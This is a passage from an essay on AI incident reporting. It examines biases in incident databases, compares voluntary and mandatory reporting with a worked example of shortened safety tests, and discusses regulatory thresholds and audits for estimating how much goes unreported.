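Gao and colleagues are less cautious about misuse. Irresponsible use received the lowest importance score in the survey but appeared in nearly a third of the incidents, and they take this as a sign that developers pay it too little attention. They may be right, but the same reasoning would imply that developers worry far too much about original training data, which scored 4.52 in the survey but appeared in only four incidents. Gao and colleagues do not draw that conclusion because they know that the database misses data problems. It could also overrepresent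 misuse, since a company that lets software decide whom to dismiss is newsworthy. In addition, the survey respondents may not have built any of the systems in the database.

Voluntary reports from engineers would have different gaps. Engineers can see faulty data, skipped tests and near misses that never reach the public, but they may not hear about harm to a user in another country. With their reports added, the database would cover more kinds of events, but its percentages would be even harder to interpret unless each entry included its source.

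### Would mandatory reporting remove the bias?

If fear and indifference keep people from reporting, one remedy is to make reporting compulsory. Agarwal and Nene recommend laws that require or encourage reporting in particular sectors. In the formula, a legal duty mainly affects the last step, the share of events judged reportable that someone reports.

Even if engineers fully obeyed a requirement to report, what they notice and what they judge reportable would still bias the record. In the first year of the invented example, engineers noticed 150 of the 300 shortened tests and judged 60 of them reportable. If they had reported all 60, along with all 50 of the blameless failures they judged reportable, the company would finally have known that shortened tests were more common than blameless failures. But it would have thought them only slightly more common, when they were three times as common.

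A precise rule could help further by leaving less to judgement. If the law required a report whenever a company released a model with less than 90 percent of its planned safety tasks complete, engineers would have to report all 150 of the shortened tests they noticed, assuming each fell below the limit. Finding the 150 they missed would require something like automatically comparing logs with test plans. Agarwal and Nene also propose standards for AI applications to report incidents automatically, which would help with failures that software can detect.

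Requiring people to report could also make them notice less, because organisations may try to escape blame by not looking for hazards, as some had in Martelaro and colleagues' interviews. If managers responded to a new law by showing the test plan to fewer people, and the share of shortened tests that anyone noticed fell from a half to a tenth, there would be at most 30 reports even if everyone obeyed the law.

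Most AI reporting laws place the duty to report on companies, so a regulator could receive a return from every AI company and still learn nothing about hazards that engineers had kept from their managers. American crime statistics have a similar gap. Participation was voluntary, yet over 98 percent of police agencies sent figures to the FBI for at least part of 2005. The national totals still left out every crime that victims had not reported to the police.

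Reporting laws usually cover only some companies and events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* presents adverse event reporting as a way to monitor AI systems after their release, and describes thresholds, such as the computing power used to train a model or its number of users, as imperfect but necessary. A company just below a threshold might report nothing, however many hazards it had. Moving the threshold would change the number of reports even if safety stayed the same, so analysts comparing reports over time would have to include only companies that the rule had covered throughout.

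Reynard thought compulsion would also make reports less informative. He wrote that mandatory systems might collect more data, but that people who had doubts about how the authorities would use their reports might answer superficially, while volunteers usually wanted someone to pursue the problem. He was defending the voluntary system he ran and gave no figures. Voluntary reports can also be poor, since some pilots send their airlines only two lines to protect themselves. Still, a law can more easily require the engineer to state that a test ended on day four than to explain candidly why nobody objected.

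A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to report a short list of clearly defined events and letting engineers report anything else confidentially to an independent body. The regulator should keep the two sets of reports separate, because the probability that an event is reported would be very different in each.

A mandatory system also gives the regulator a reason to audit, and audits can measure the remaining bias. Suppose inspectors examine a random sample of a company's safety tests, find that managers cut ten of them short, and discover that the company reported only four. They would have evidence that the company was breaking the law, and a first estimate that it reported 40 percent of such events. With only ten cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent. The regulator could narrow that range by auditing more tests at the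 same company. If it pooled results from several companies to save money, it would have to assume that their engineers were equally willing to report.
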